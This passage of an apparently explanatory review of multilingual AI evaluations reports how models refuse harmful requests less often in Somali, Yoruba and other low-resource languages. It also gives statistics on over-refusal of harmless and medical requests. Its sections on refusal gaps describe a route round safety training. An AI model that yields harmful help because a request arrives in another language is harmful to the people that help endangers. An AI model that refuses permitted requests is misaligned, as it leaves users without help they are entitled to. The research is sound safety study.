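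The team's corrections to the questions could have hidden some real gaps. They looked for translated questions that most of the strong models got wrong, had Gemini translate them again, and repeated this or reworded the questions until models could solve them. If the models had failed because their Telugu was weak, a simpler rewording might have concealed that weakness. The scoring repair doesn't have this bias, and it recovered ten of the 17.6 points that GPT-5 had lost in French.

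In any case, the repairs did not close every gap. The table shows how far models were behind their own English scores, in percentage points:

| Model | French, before | French, after | Swahili, before | Swahili, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 17.6 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11.6 | 2.0 | 12.0 | 8.4 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.2 | 4.0 | 13.2 | 12.0 |
| GPT OSS 20B | 13.2 | 2.0 | 22.0 | 18.4 |

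For the three open models, the translated test accounted for most of the French gap but less than half of the Swahili gap. Before the repairs, Gemma 3 12B looked slightly worse in French than in Swahili. Afterwards, its Swahili gap was three times as large as its French gap.

The strongest models now score close to 100% in every language, so MGSM can no longer distinguish between them. This ceiling effect is the opposite of the floor effect in WinoGrande. Some models may also have seen the questions during training. Even a valid gap in maths scores might be weak evidence of a difference in language understanding, since *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) found that most errors on multilingual reasoning tests come from faulty logic or arithmetic rather than misreading the question.

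### Puzzles that can always be made harder

*XLGoBench* (Jain, Jyothi and colleagues, 2026) addresses both the translation problem and the ceiling. A program generates puzzles from a few templates, about five per prompt, which native speakers can check by hand. In one puzzle, the model starts in a room, receives a sequence of keys, and must work out which room it ends up in. The program can add rooms until any model fails. Names are codes such as A1234, and the format instructions stay in English.

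The team tested four models on five such puzzles in English, Arabic, Hindi, Japanese, Chinese, Tamil and Telugu. On the easiest versions, accuracy was close to 100% in every language, which suggests that the translated templates make sense. On the hardest it was close to zero. In between, it often fell sooner in the other languages than in English. Jain and colleagues fit a smooth curve to each language's results and report the largest difference:

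largest gap = English accuracy at *c*\* − other language's accuracy at *c*\*

Here *c*\* is the level of difficulty at which the two curves are furthest apart. For Gemini 3 Flash on the rooms puzzle, *c*\* was about 670 rooms, where the model scored 85.6% in English and 32.1% in Hindi, a gap of 53.5 points. This is the worst case; averaged over all levels of difficulty, the model scored 52.9% in English and 29.6% in Hindi, a gap of 23 points.

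Bad translation is an unlikely cause of the gaps. The team translated the templates for the worst-performing languages back into English and found no significant change in accuracy for the two models they checked. But the gaps are erratic. Gemini 3 Flash had no significant gap in any language on a version of the rooms puzzle in which each key leads to one of two rooms with a stated probability. GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 25 points higher in Chinese than in English at finding the shortest chain of friends between two people. The largest gaps were in Tamil and Telugu, which probably have the least training text of the six languages.

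Jain and colleagues call a gap on their puzzles sufficient but not necessary evidence of a wider gap. A model with equal scores across languages might still be worse at, for example, creative writing in Telugu. It is also unclear what the gaps measure. The models understood the Telugu sentences well enough to solve short puzzles almost perfectly and fell behind only when they had to keep track of hundreds of facts, which is a different weakness from misreading a pronoun in a single sentence.

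### Proverbs without an English original

Another way to avoid translation is to write the test in each language from the start. In *ADAGE*, Haj Ahmed and Grissom (2026) collected proverbs in Amharic, Arabic and Japanese. The model reads a short story and chooses which of four proverbs fits it. In one Japanese item, a maths teacher checks exam papers twice before handing them out, and the answer is "Tap the stone bridge before crossing." They tested 14 open models, all with at most 35 billion parameters. As an English baseline, they used an existing proverb test with five options.

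| Language | Best model's accuracy | Chance-corrected accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 41.3% | 22% |
| Arabic | 70.1% | 60% |
| English | 83.0% | 79% |
| Japanese | 93.0% | 91% |

No item appears in more than one language, so the differences between these scores are not strictly accuracy gaps. The Japanese test has only 100 items, based on a collection of 69 proverbs, some of which have close equivalents elsewhere, such as "one stone, two birds". The Arabic test has 1,222 items and the Amharic test 716. Without scores from native speakers on the same items, we can't tell whether a low score comes from a hard test or a weak model. Haj Ahmed and Grissom write in their abstract that accuracy drops by 12 to 52 points relative to English on the native tests, but in their results nine of the 14 models scored higher in Japanese than in English. They accept that the English test is only partly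 comparable.

The untranslated items could also contain bad text. The proverbs came from native sources, but a language model, GPT-OSS-120B, wrote the stories, and it may write poor Amharic. Three judge models flagged 35.3% of the Amharic items as doubtful, compared with 4.4% in Arabic and 0.7% in Japanese, though the judges had trouble with Amharic. But a native speaker who read 100 of the Amharic stories found them all coherent. Excluding the flagged items changed the scores of the five best models by at most 1.3 points.

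Comparisons within a language are safer. One of the three wrong proverbs in each item comes from an unrelated theme and should be the easiest to reject. In Arabic, the models chose it least often of the three, but in Amharic they chose all three almost equally often, as if they could not follow the story. Larger models also gained much less in Amharic than in Arabic. Garbled stories could produce the same pattern, but GPT-4o did about equally badly on the human-translated Amharic WinoGrande, where its chance-corrected accuracy was 19%. The two tests have different flaws, so their agreement makes it likely that these models really are weak in Amharic.

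Native tests may also measure local knowledge that a translated test leaves out. *Gold vs. Translation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) ranked 29 models on translated MMLU questions and on native tests in five Nordic and Baltic languages. Agreement between the rankings, measured by Kendall's tau (1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones), was 0.89 for native exams that overlap with MMLU's subjects but only 0.51 for a test of facts about Sweden. If there are no ties, the translated and native tests agree on which of two models is better about 94% of the time in the first case and 75% in the second. The test about Sweden also required written answers instead of multiple choice, which may explain part of the disagreement.

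### The part of the gap that survives

For the strongest models in well-resourced languages, careful testing removes nearly all of the gap on these tests. GPT-5's French gap in school maths falls to about a point, and the gap for proprietary models on the Estonian WinoGrande is also about a point or less. XLGoBench shows that differences can reappear when the task is hard enough. Open models still have a gap of 6.6 points in Estonian, and the three open models in the MGSM comparison still have gaps of 8 to 18 points in Swahili.

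The African WinoGrande gap is too large for bad translation to explain most of it. GPT-4o averaged 62.3% in the eight languages for which Alhanai and colleagues commissioned new translations, 21.6 points below its English score. At least one evaluator called the translation completely wrong for 5.3% of items. If GPT-4o failed all of these, removing them would raise its average to 62.3 / 0.947 = 65.8%, still 18 points below English. Subtler faults may account for a few more points, as they did in the machine-translated Estonian test, and probably for more in a language such as Bambara, where machine translation is likely to be worse and fewer people can check it. Even subtracting twice the four-point Estonian loss would leave a gap of about ten points.

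## Do models refuse harmful requests less often in lower-resource languages?

In 2023 and 2024, researchers began testing model safety in many languages with sets of harmful requests such as MultiJail and XSafety, and found more unsafe answers outside English. On MultiJail, ChatGPT and GPT-4 gave harmful answers roughly three times as often in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones, according to the summary in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues, 2026). Most later studies also found fewer refusals outside English, and Aziz and colleagues found that models refuse fewer harmful requests in the lower resource tiers. Several of these studies also recorded what models did when they didn't refuse, and often the models didn't help with the request either.

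### One hundred requests in English and Somali

Somali has 15 to 20 million native speakers but little text for training models. *SomaliBench Eval* (Dahir, 2026) pairs 100 harmful requests from two standard English collections, HarmBench and AdvBench, with Somali translations. The requests cover seven categories, including privacy, misinformation and self-harm.

Four small open models each responded to every request once in each language, which gave 800 responses in total. The models were Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, Google's Gemma 2 9B, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B and Cohere's Aya 23 8B. Each request came with the same English instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest. A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, labelled each response as refused, complied or unclear.

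| Model | Refused in English | Refused in Somali | Refusal gap, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 7% | 93 (88 to 98) |
| Aya 23 8B | 83% | 5% | 78 (68 to 87) |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 96% | 25% | 71 (61 to 80) |
| Gemma 2 9B | 100% | 60% | 40 (31 to 50) |

The gap appeared in every category. Averaged over the models, it ranged from 53 points for misinformation to 80 for privacy, although no category has more than 20 requests.

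The judge declined to label 34 of the responses because of its safety training, so Dahir, a native speaker, labelled them. Dahir also checked 74 of the judge's labels and agreed with all of them. This agreement is weaker evidence of the judge's accuracy than it sounds, because Dahir had also translated the requests and most of the responses were easy to classify. Refusals tended to be short and formulaic, and many of the unclear responses were in the wrong language or plainly incoherent.

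### How likely is such a gap by chance?

Because the same requests appear in both languages, the results come in pairs. Here is an invented example with 20 requests:

| Invented figures | Refused in the other language | Not refused in the other language |
|---|---|---|
| Refused in English | 9 | 8 |
| Not refused in English | 1 | 2 |

The model refused 17 of 20 requests in English (85%) and 10 of 20 in the other language (50%), a gap of 35 points.

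McNemar's test ignores the 11 requests with the same result in both languages and looks at the nine where the result changed. If language made no difference, each of these nine would be equally likely to change in either direction, like a coin toss. Here they split eight to one. There is one way for nine tosses to give no heads and nine ways for them to give exactly one, so the probability of a split at least this uneven, in either direction, is:

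p = 2 × (1 + 9) / 2⁹ = 20 / 512 = 0.04

Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if this probability is below 0.05, so the invented gap just qualifies.

The paired bootstrap estimates how precisely the test measured the gap. A program draws 20 requests at random from the original 20, allowing repeats, and calculates the gap in the new set. It repeats this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. In the example, the interval runs from about 10 to 60 points, so 20 requests are enough to show that a gap exists, but they give only a rough estimate of its size. Each draw keeps a request's results in the two languages together, because some requests are more likely than others to be refused in any language.

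The refusal gaps in Dahir's results are far too large to be luck. Llama refused 93 requests only in English and none only in Somali, a split as unlikely as 93 coin tosses all landing the same way (p = 2 × 10⁻²⁸). Gemma's split of 40 to none has a probability of about two in a trillion by chance. But these calculations don't show whether the models gave dangerous help in Somali or could barely write the language.

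### Refused, complied or unclear

The full set of labels shows which of these happened. No English response was unclear.

| Model | English: refused | English: complied | Somali: refused | Somali: complied | Somali: unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100 | 0 | 7 | 12 | 81 |
| Aya 23 8B | 83 | 17 | 5 | 4 | 91 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 96 | 4 | 25 | 4 | 71 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 100 | 0 | 60 | 10 | 30 |
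| All four | 379 | 21 | 97 | 30 | 273 |

The models complied with 30 of 400 harmful requests in Somali and 21 of 400 in English. They refused 282 fewer requests in Somali, but 273 unclear responses account for nearly all of that difference. If the only labels are refused and not refused, the unclear responses count as failures to refuse, and the totals of 303 in Somali and 21 in English look like a fourteenfold increase in danger.

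In three of the four models, most Somali responses were unclear. Aya had a refusal gap of 78 points but complied with fewer harmful requests in Somali than in English. Gemma had the smallest gap, yet it gave the most usable harmful answers. Dahir reread the 30 Somali responses marked as complied and found nine coherent Somali passages, all from Gemma. The other 21 were short, garbled or in a mixture of languages, though some contained technical text that might still be usable.

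If the unclear responses are left out, the gaps for Gemma and Qwen shrink to 14 and 10 points. Gemma refused in 60 of its 70 clear Somali responses and Qwen in 25 of 29, about 86% in both cases. Llama refused in only seven of 19, which still leaves a gap of 63 points. This calculation isn't quite fair either, since the requests that a model can answer clearly in Somali may be easier or harder to recognise as harmful than the rest.

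Dahir later gave the models 50 harmless Somali requests. Gemma stayed on topic in 62% of its responses and was helpful in 32%, while the other three models were helpful in at most 2%. Most of the unclear output therefore probably comes from weak Somali and has little to do with safety. Gemma also refused 60% of the harmful requests but only 4% of the harmless ones, so its refusals depended on whether a request was harmful. Aya refused 5% of the harmful requests and 34% of the harmless ones, so its few refusals of harmful requests are hardly evidence of caution.

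Some features of the test may have widened the refusal gap. Three of the models ran in compressed form, which can damage a model's Somali more than its English. The English requests have been public for years, and developers may have trained their models to refuse those exact requests. The English safety instruction may also work better when the request is in English.

### Fourteen requests in four Nigerian languages

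A much smaller test uses a stronger model. Faruna (2026), in *LSR*, gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash 14 harmful requests each in English, Yoruba, Igbo, Hausa and Igala, a language with about two million speakers. Faruna defines a measure called Refusal Centroid Drift, the share of a model's English refusals that disappears in another language:

drift = 1 − (refusal rate in the other language / refusal rate in English)

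For Igala this gives 1 − 35/90 = 0.61. But Faruna reports a drift of 0.55, which is the plain difference, 0.90 − 0.35. The values for the other languages are also plain differences, so the reported drift values are refusal gaps.

| Language | Refusal rate | Reported drift | Drift by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | about 90% | 0 | 0 |
| Yoruba | about 55% | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| Igbo | about 50% | 0.40 | 0.44 |
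| Hausa | about 40% | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Igala | about 35% | 0.55 | 0.61 |

With 14 requests, each one changes a language's refusal rate by about seven percentage points. If the rounded rates correspond to 13 refusals in English, eight in Yoruba and five in Igala, McNemar's test gives a p-value of at least 0.06 for the gap between English and Yoruba and at least 0.008 for the gap between English and Igala. The Igala gap is therefore probably not due to chance, while the Yoruba gap falls just short of the usual threshold for significance. Faruna interprets the order of the four languages as a sign that refusal weakens as training text becomes scarcer, but Yoruba and Igala differ by only about three requests.

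Faruna's method of detecting refusals is a bigger problem. A program searched each response for English phrases such as "I cannot" and also counted very short responses as refusals. It would therefore count a longer refusal written in Yoruba as compliance, as Faruna acknowledges, and it would do the same with a long stretch of nonsense. Faruna also wrote the requests in the four Nigerian languages separately and in a less direct style instead of translating the English ones, so the wording changes along with the language. Gemini did give harmful answers in all four languages, with one documented example in each, but the rates probably overstate how much of the drop in refusals is due to language.

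### When a model does not understand the request

Anyanwu and colleagues used human annotators instead of a judge model. They wrote or adapted 400 harmful English requests for a Nigerian setting and had them translated into Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, a creole that shares much of its vocabulary with English. Two native speakers of each language then judged a sample of the responses from six models. They confirmed the refusals a keyword search had flagged, and recorded whether each response was harmful and whether it showed that the model understood the request.

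| Model | Refused, English → Yoruba | Harmful, English → Yoruba | Understood, English → Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 69% → 55% | 13% → 6% | 98% → 92% |
| GPT-4o mini | 47% → 1% | 18% → 41% | 50% → 72% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38% → 0% | 16% → 31% | 74% → 31% |
| Qwen3 32B | 34% → 1% | 13% → 1% | 99% → 8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21% → 0% | 34% → 11% | 82% → 8% |
| Aya 101 | 5% → 0% | 60% → 25% | 68% → 28% |
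| Average | 36% → 10% | 26% → 19% | 79% → 40% |

Five of the six models almost never refused in Yoruba, yet harmful answers became rarer on average. Anyanwu and colleagues argue that a low rate of harm in a language can simply reflect poor comprehension. Only 1% of Qwen3's answers in Yoruba were harmful, but it understood just 8% of the requests. Llama 3.1 8B sometimes repeated the request over and over, and Aya 101 sometimes repeated a Yoruba greeting.

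Weak comprehension can reduce harm, but it does not do so reliably. Llama 3.3 70B understood far less in Yoruba than in English, yet its harmful answers nearly doubled. GPT-4o mini, which showed understanding in 72% of its responses, gave more than twice as many harmful answers in Yoruba as in English.

The English comprehension scores may be too low for models that refuse tersely. GPT-4o mini surely understands more than half of a set of plain English requests, but it refused 47% of them, and a brief refusal may not have given the annotators enough evidence that it had understood. If so, part of its apparent improvement in Yoruba comes from its having stopped refusing.

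Gemini 2.0 Flash is the exception among the six models. It understood nearly everything in Yoruba, refused more than half of the requests and gave slightly fewer harmful answers than in English. With 120 responses per model and language, the difference in harmful answers is about eight responses and may be due to chance. Faruna found that the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash refused a similar share in Yoruba, about 55%. In English, however, Faruna's blunter requests drew refusals about 90% of the time, compared with 69% for those of Anyanwu and colleagues. The size of a refusal gap can therefore depend as much on the refusal rate in English as on the rate in the other language.

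In Nigerian Pidgin, the average refusal rate was 30%, only six points below English, but harmful answers rose from 26% to 31%. Llama 3.3 70B refused almost as often in Pidgin (36%) as in English (38%), yet its share of harmful answers rose from 16% to 31%. Qwen3's rose from 13% to 28%. In English, these models often gave harmless answers instead of refusing, but in Pidgin more of the answers they gave were harmful. Refusal rates alone would suggest that Yoruba was more dangerous than Pidgin, but the models gave more harmful answers in Pidgin, which they understood much better.

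### Larger and more recent models

Akinode, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TukaBench*, covered more recent systems in English and seven African languages: Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Chichewa, Swahili, Yoruba and Xhosa. A judge model sorted the responses into refused, harmful and "deflected", the last meaning neither a refusal nor real help. These are the results for some of the models, with the African languages averaged:

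| Model | Refused, English | Refused, African languages | Harmful, English | Harmful, African languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 56.3% | 17.8% | 39.9% | 38.1% |
| GPT-4o | 79.0% | 60.7% | 16.5% | 23.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 90.7% | 83.1% | 5.8% | 9.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.0% | 43.4% | 13.9% | 32.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.0% | 53.6% | 2.1% | 2.4% |
| Grok 4.3 | 78.7% | 78.1% | 17.9% | 11.6% |

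Similar drops in refusals can have very different effects on how often models give harmful answers. GPT-3.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 both refused harmful requests about 38 points less often in the African languages than in English. GPT-3.5 gave slightly fewer harmful answers than in English, because it mostly deflected, while Haiku gave more than twice as many.

The refusal gap shrank across generations of OpenAI's models, from 38.5 points for GPT-3.5 to 18.3 for GPT-4o and 7.6 for GPT-5.2. Progress was less uniform across companies, and Gemini 3.1 Pro still had a gap of 22 points, though with no real increase in harm. It deflected 44% of the requests in the African languages but also 22% in English, where comprehension is very unlikely to be the problem. Some of its deflections are probably polite ways of avoiding the request, so this label does not always mean that a model was confused. Parts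 of the test are deliberately difficult, so the differences between languages are more informative than the rates themselves.

Model size seems to affect whether a response judged harmless is actually a refusal. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) studied models that could read a web page before answering a harmful request. They took responses that a judge had marked as not harmful and had a model check how many were refusals.

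| Language of the request | Small open models (3–14 billion parameters) | Larger open models (27–31 billion) | Closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 70.1% | 72.9% | 90.9% |
| Hindi | 47.9% | 78.0% | 92.2% |
| Swahili | 43.6% | 66.3% | 82.4% |
| Igbo | 27.3% | 55.2% | 65.6% |
| Lao | 23.3% | 73.6% | 88.2% |

Most of the remaining responses were unusable, though a few proved harmful. In the small models, 64.3% of all responses were harmful in English, compared with 52.7% across Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole. Refusals stayed near 25% while unusable answers rose from 8.2% to 22.0%, so the drop in harmful responses reflected lower competence rather than more caution. In the closed models, responses without harmful content were usually real refusals in every language tested. No human checked these automatic labels, which may be unreliable in Igbo or Lao.

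*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models, including some of the newest in these studies, on milder requests. These sought help with gaining power or taking it from someone else, without naming any harmful or illegal means. A further group of requests was unrelated to power but tends to be refused for other reasons. Averaged over the models, refusal rates for each type of request differed by at most five points across the eight languages, which included Hindi and Swahili.

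Individual models refused noticeably more in some languages than in others, but the pattern differed from model to model. Swahili had the most refusals when a user wanted to gain power at nobody's expense, and the fewest when the request was unrelated to power.

This result seems to contradict the large gaps in Somali and Yoruba. The milder requests and newer models are likely reasons, but the scoring rule also matters. Martorell and colleagues count a response that fails to engage with the request as a refusal, while Dahir does not. If Dahir had followed their rule and counted all the unclear responses as refusals, the four models together would have these rates:

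English: 379 / 400 = 94.8%; Somali: (97 + 273) / 400 = 92.5%

The average refusal gap would drop from 70.5 points to just over two, without any change in what the models wrote. Martorell and colleagues did exclude two models from their comparison of languages because the models' Swahili was unusable, which limits the problem in their own data.

### Refusals of harmless questions

Medical questions are a useful test for over-refusal because people have good reasons to ask about drugs, symptoms and risks. In *HealMed*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) translated medical questions from English into eight languages, and two medical experts reviewed each translation. They counted explicit refusals among 400 open-ended answers per language and model, treating an answer as a refusal only if the model declined and gave no substantive information.

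| Language | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Thai | 0.25% | 0.25% | 0% | 0% |
| Swahili | 1.50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Zulu | 2.00% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| All nine languages | 0.44% | 0.03% | 0.06% | 0% |

GPT-4o refused six questions in Swahili and eight in Zulu but none in English. McNemar's test gives p-values of 0.03 for Swahili and 0.008 for Zulu, so GPT-4o was probably a little more reluctant to answer in these languages. The newer models refused almost nothing. Two of GPT-5.4's 3,600 answers were refusals, one in Portuguese and one in Japanese. Chen and colleagues caution that such differences may come from a provider's policies as well as from the model.

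For people asking in Swahili or Zulu, bad answers were a bigger problem than refusals. Across ten models, most of them open, a judge model gave a low overall score to 10.3% of the answers in English, 47.2% in Swahili and 59.7% in Zulu. Almost a third of the Zulu answers were in the wrong language or switched between languages. GPT-5.4 was an exception and scored about the same on average in the lower-resource languages as in the others.

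These medical questions mostly do not sound dangerous, so they are a fairly easy test of over-refusal. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) reports a harder one, with harmless requests that closely resemble harmful ones. The refusal rates for three open models do not follow the amount of text available in a language:

| Language | Apertus | Olmo | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 14.3% | 6.5% | 25.0% |
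| Arabic | 7.5% | 44.8% | 7.1% |
| Chinese | 8.6% | 10.2% | 5.9% |
| Czech | 7.0% | 47.9% | 11.3% |

Olmo refused nearly half of the harmless requests in Czech but few in Amharic, while Llama refused far more in Amharic than in Czech. After additional safety training in many languages, both Apertus and Llama stopped refusing harmless requests in Amharic. Having little training text in a language therefore doesn't inevitably lead to high over-refusal.

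### Which models the studies cover

Some of these studies are very recent, but the models in them are often one or two years older.

| Study | Most recent models tested | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Dahir | Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Aya 23, all from 2024 | Harmful |
| Anyanwu and colleagues | Gemini 2.0 Flash, Qwen3 32B | Harmful |
| Faruna | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Harmful |
| Nawal and colleagues | Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen 3.5, Gemma 4 | Harmful, with a web page to read |
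| Akinode and colleagues | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.3 | Harmful |
| Chen and colleagues | GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash for refusals; Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 for accuracy only | Harmless medical questions |
| Martorell and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Luna, among others | Borderline |

The largest refusal gaps come from small models from 2024, which often could not write a sensible sentence in the test language. People still use such models because anyone can download and run them cheaply, but their results provide little evidence about the leading systems of late 2026. None of the studies of plainly harmful requests includes the flagship models released in September 2026.

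The trend in OpenAI's models may not hold for these newer systems. Claude Haiku 4.5 is from roughly the same generation as GPT-5.2, but its harmful answers still more than doubled in the African languages. Better command of a language could also make the remaining failures more serious, because a model that fails to refuse would give a fluent answer where an older one produced nonsense.

Even less is known about the languages with the least text. Akinode and colleagues chose better-resourced African languages so that the models would understand enough for the test to be meaningful. For a language such as Igala, the evidence on a commercial model consists of Faruna's 14 requests.

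## Does refusal fail because the model does not recognise harm, or because it does not act on it?

The way to fix a model that answers harmful requests in Amharic depends on why it answers them. If it cannot tell them from harmless requests, it needs to learn more Amharic, but if it can tell them apart and still doesn't refuse, it may need only a small adjustment.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, attribute failed refusals to weak recognition of harm. They found that a model's internal representations of harmful and harmless requests overlap more in other languages than in English. According to Aziz and colleagues, Verma and Bharadwaj's *The Hidden Space of Safety* (2025) takes a similar view. The low comprehension scores that Anyanwu and colleagues recorded in Yoruba are also consistent with this explanation.

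Aziz and colleagues argue that models often recognise harm but fail to act on it. In *LASA*, Yang, Liu and colleagues likewise describe a mismatch between a model's understanding, which is largely shared across languages, and its safety training, which favours high-resource ones. *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages* also argues that the refusal mechanism is present but does not activate in Yoruba, Igbo, Igala and Hausa.

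### A direction for harm

To tell the two explanations apart, researchers examine a model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer of the model produces to represent every word or word fragment. They treat each list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues showed that, for English requests, a single direction in this space largely controls whether a model refuses.

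To find such a direction, Aziz and colleagues run harmful and harmless requests through a model and record the activations at the last word fragment of each request. They average the activations for each group, subtract one average from the other, and scale the result to a length of 1:

v = (μ_harmful − μ_harmless) / ‖μ_harmful − μ_harmless‖

Here μ is an average and the double bars stand for length. The result, v, is the harmfulness direction. The harmfulness score of a request x is the projection of its activations h(x) onto v, which measures how far along that direction they lie:

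s(x) = h(x) · v

Suppose activations had only two numbers, with averages of (5, 4) for harmful requests and (2, 0) for harmless ones. Dividing the difference, (3, 4), by its length, 5, gives v = (0.6, 0.8). A request with activations (4, 5) scores 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 5 = 6.4. The harmful average scores 6.2 and the harmless average 1.2, so this request looks harmful.

### Do harmful and harmless requests overlap?

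Wang and colleagues built a test called PolyRefuse by using Google Translate to translate English requests into 13 other languages. They found that the refusal direction is much the same in most of these languages. Adding a direction computed from English, German or Thai to a model's activations made it refuse more in other languages. Even in Yoruba, adding the English direction cut the share of harmful requests that Gemma 2 9B complied with from 58% to 28%.

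Since the languages seemed to share a refusal mechanism, the team looked for another reason why it fails. They measured how cleanly harmful and harmless requests separate, using the silhouette score. For each request, this compares the average distance to others of its own kind (a) with the average distance to requests of the other kind (b):

silhouette = (b − a) / the larger of a and b

The table shows each model's compliance rate with harmful requests, followed by its average silhouette score. A silhouette score near 1 means that the two groups are tight and far apart, and a score near 0 means that they overlap.

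| Language | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9%; 0.50 | 9.6%; 0.39 | 0.4%; 0.31 |
| German | 3.5%; 0.22 | 13.5%; 0.24 | 1.4%; 0.29 |
| Chinese | 11.9%; 0.23 | 14.9%; 0.20 | 3.1%; 0.28 |
| Thai | 10.0%; 0.24 | 21.0%; 0.21 | 4.5%; 0.28 |
| Yoruba | 82.9%; 0.32 | 74.0%; 0.29 | 56.6%; 0.23 |

English has the best separation between harmful and harmless requests in every model. Wang and colleagues also found that the harmful requests a model answered tended to lie between the refused requests and the harmless ones. But overlap does not explain the results for Yoruba in Llama and Qwen, where it has the second-best separation of the five languages and by far the highest compliance with harmful requests. Only Gemma shows the pattern that weak recognition would predict.

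The silhouette score can also be low even when harmful and harmless requests are separable, because it depends on every difference between requests, including those unrelated to harm. Suppose that each request has 101 activations. The first is exactly 2 for harmful requests and 0 for harmless ones, so it separates them perfectly, while the other 100 vary at random with a standard deviation of 1. Two requests of the same kind are then about 14.1 apart and two of different kinds about 14.3 apart, which gives a silhouette score of only 0.01.

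Wang and colleagues examined the layer where refusal is triggered, and they add that a model must identify harm before it can refuse. Overlap at that layer could therefore mean that the model recognised the harm earlier but the signal weakened before reaching it, which would be a failure to act.

Stronger support for weak recognition comes from Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, which adds Belarusian, Tajik and Bashkir, a Turkic language spoken in Russia. These are the results for Qwen 2.5 14B:

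| Language | Complied with harmful requests | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9% | 0.356 |
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 0.169 |
| Yoruba | 61.5% | 0.085 |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 0.046 |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 0.065 |

In this model, compliance was higher in languages with worse separation, except that Bashkir and Tajik were in reverse order. Adding the English direction reduced compliance to 1% in Belarusian, but only to 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik.

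Ivanova also concluded that directions computed from Bashkir and Tajik requests have no reliable effect on refusal in any language. However, suppressing the Tajik direction raised compliance in Belarusian from 24.7% to 71.9%, so the direction evidently carries some information about harm. The Bashkir direction was almost unrelated to the English one at layer 30, where Ivanova measured separation, but resembled it more at layers 35 to 40. The model may therefore register some of the harm in Bashkir at different layers than in English.

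These results rely on one model and machine translation. Ivanova, who knows Russian, Turkish and Farsi but is not a native speaker of the three languages, checked the translations. Bad translation could also blur the difference between harmful and harmless requests, and it would be most likely in the languages with the least text.

### Refusal rates in 23 languages

Aziz and colleagues extended PolyRefuse to 23 languages, which they sorted into three tiers by share of Common Crawl. Three models refused an average of 87.9% of harmful requests in the highest tier, 78.9% in the middle tier and 43.9% in the lowest.

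| Tier | Language | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | English | 89.5% | 97.9% | 92.7% |
| High | German | 87.2% | 95.5% | 81.3% |
| High | French | 85.1% | 95.3% | 90.7% |
| High | Spanish | 85.7% | 94.2% | 87.9% |
| High | Italian | 87.2% | 95.6% | 87.4% |
| High | Dutch | 85.3% | 95.3% | 88.3% |
| High | Polish | 87.6% | 94.9% | 80.6% |
| High | Russian | 86.4% | 94.2% | 86.9% |
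| High | Chinese | 81.3% | 92.1% | 82.0% |
| High | Japanese | 80.8% | 89.7% | 57.0% |
| Medium | Arabic | 82.5% | 93.5% | 79.7% |
| Medium | Korean | 77.3% | 88.3% | 50.5% |
| Medium | Thai | 81.5% | 92.8% | 71.3% |
| Medium | Greek | 76.6% | 94.4% | 75.2% |
| Medium | Hebrew | 69.6% | 93.5% | 76.6% |
| Medium | Hindi | 66.3% | 92.7% | 67.0% |
| Medium | Persian | 67.0% | 92.3% | 68.0% |
| Low | Swahili | 22.9% | 86.2% | 38.6% |
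| Low | Amharic | 4.4% | 72.7% | 9.8% |
| Low | Burmese | 29.5% | 54.9% | 40.2% |
| Low | Khmer | 31.1% | 74.3% | 44.8% |
| Low | Sinhala | 41.4% | 67.0% | 40.9% |
| Low | Yoruba | 43.5% | 66.6% | 20.8% |

Refusal rates varied as much between models as between languages. Gemma refused more often in Swahili than Llama did in German, while Qwen refused almost nothing in Amharic. In the lowest tier, the models refused only 9.8% of harmless requests on average, so they had not begun to refuse at random, although Yoruba was an exception for Qwen and Gemma. Some of the non-refusals were probably unclear responses, since the judge was told to count garbled and off-topic replies as non-refusals.

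The team then checked whether the models' activations still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. They computed one harmfulness direction from all ten high-resource languages and used it to score requests in the other 13. They measured separation by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Most languages were above 0.85, and even the weakest were far above chance. In several cases, a model's activations separated the requests well, but the model rarely refused the harmful ones.

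### How scores can separate but not trigger refusal

AUC depends only on the order of the scores, while refusal seems to depend on how high they are. Aziz and colleagues found that the scores of harmful requests shift downward in lower-resource languages. An invented example shows the effect. Suppose that a model refuses any request with a score above 8:

| Invented scores | Harmful requests | Harmless requests | Harmful requests refused |
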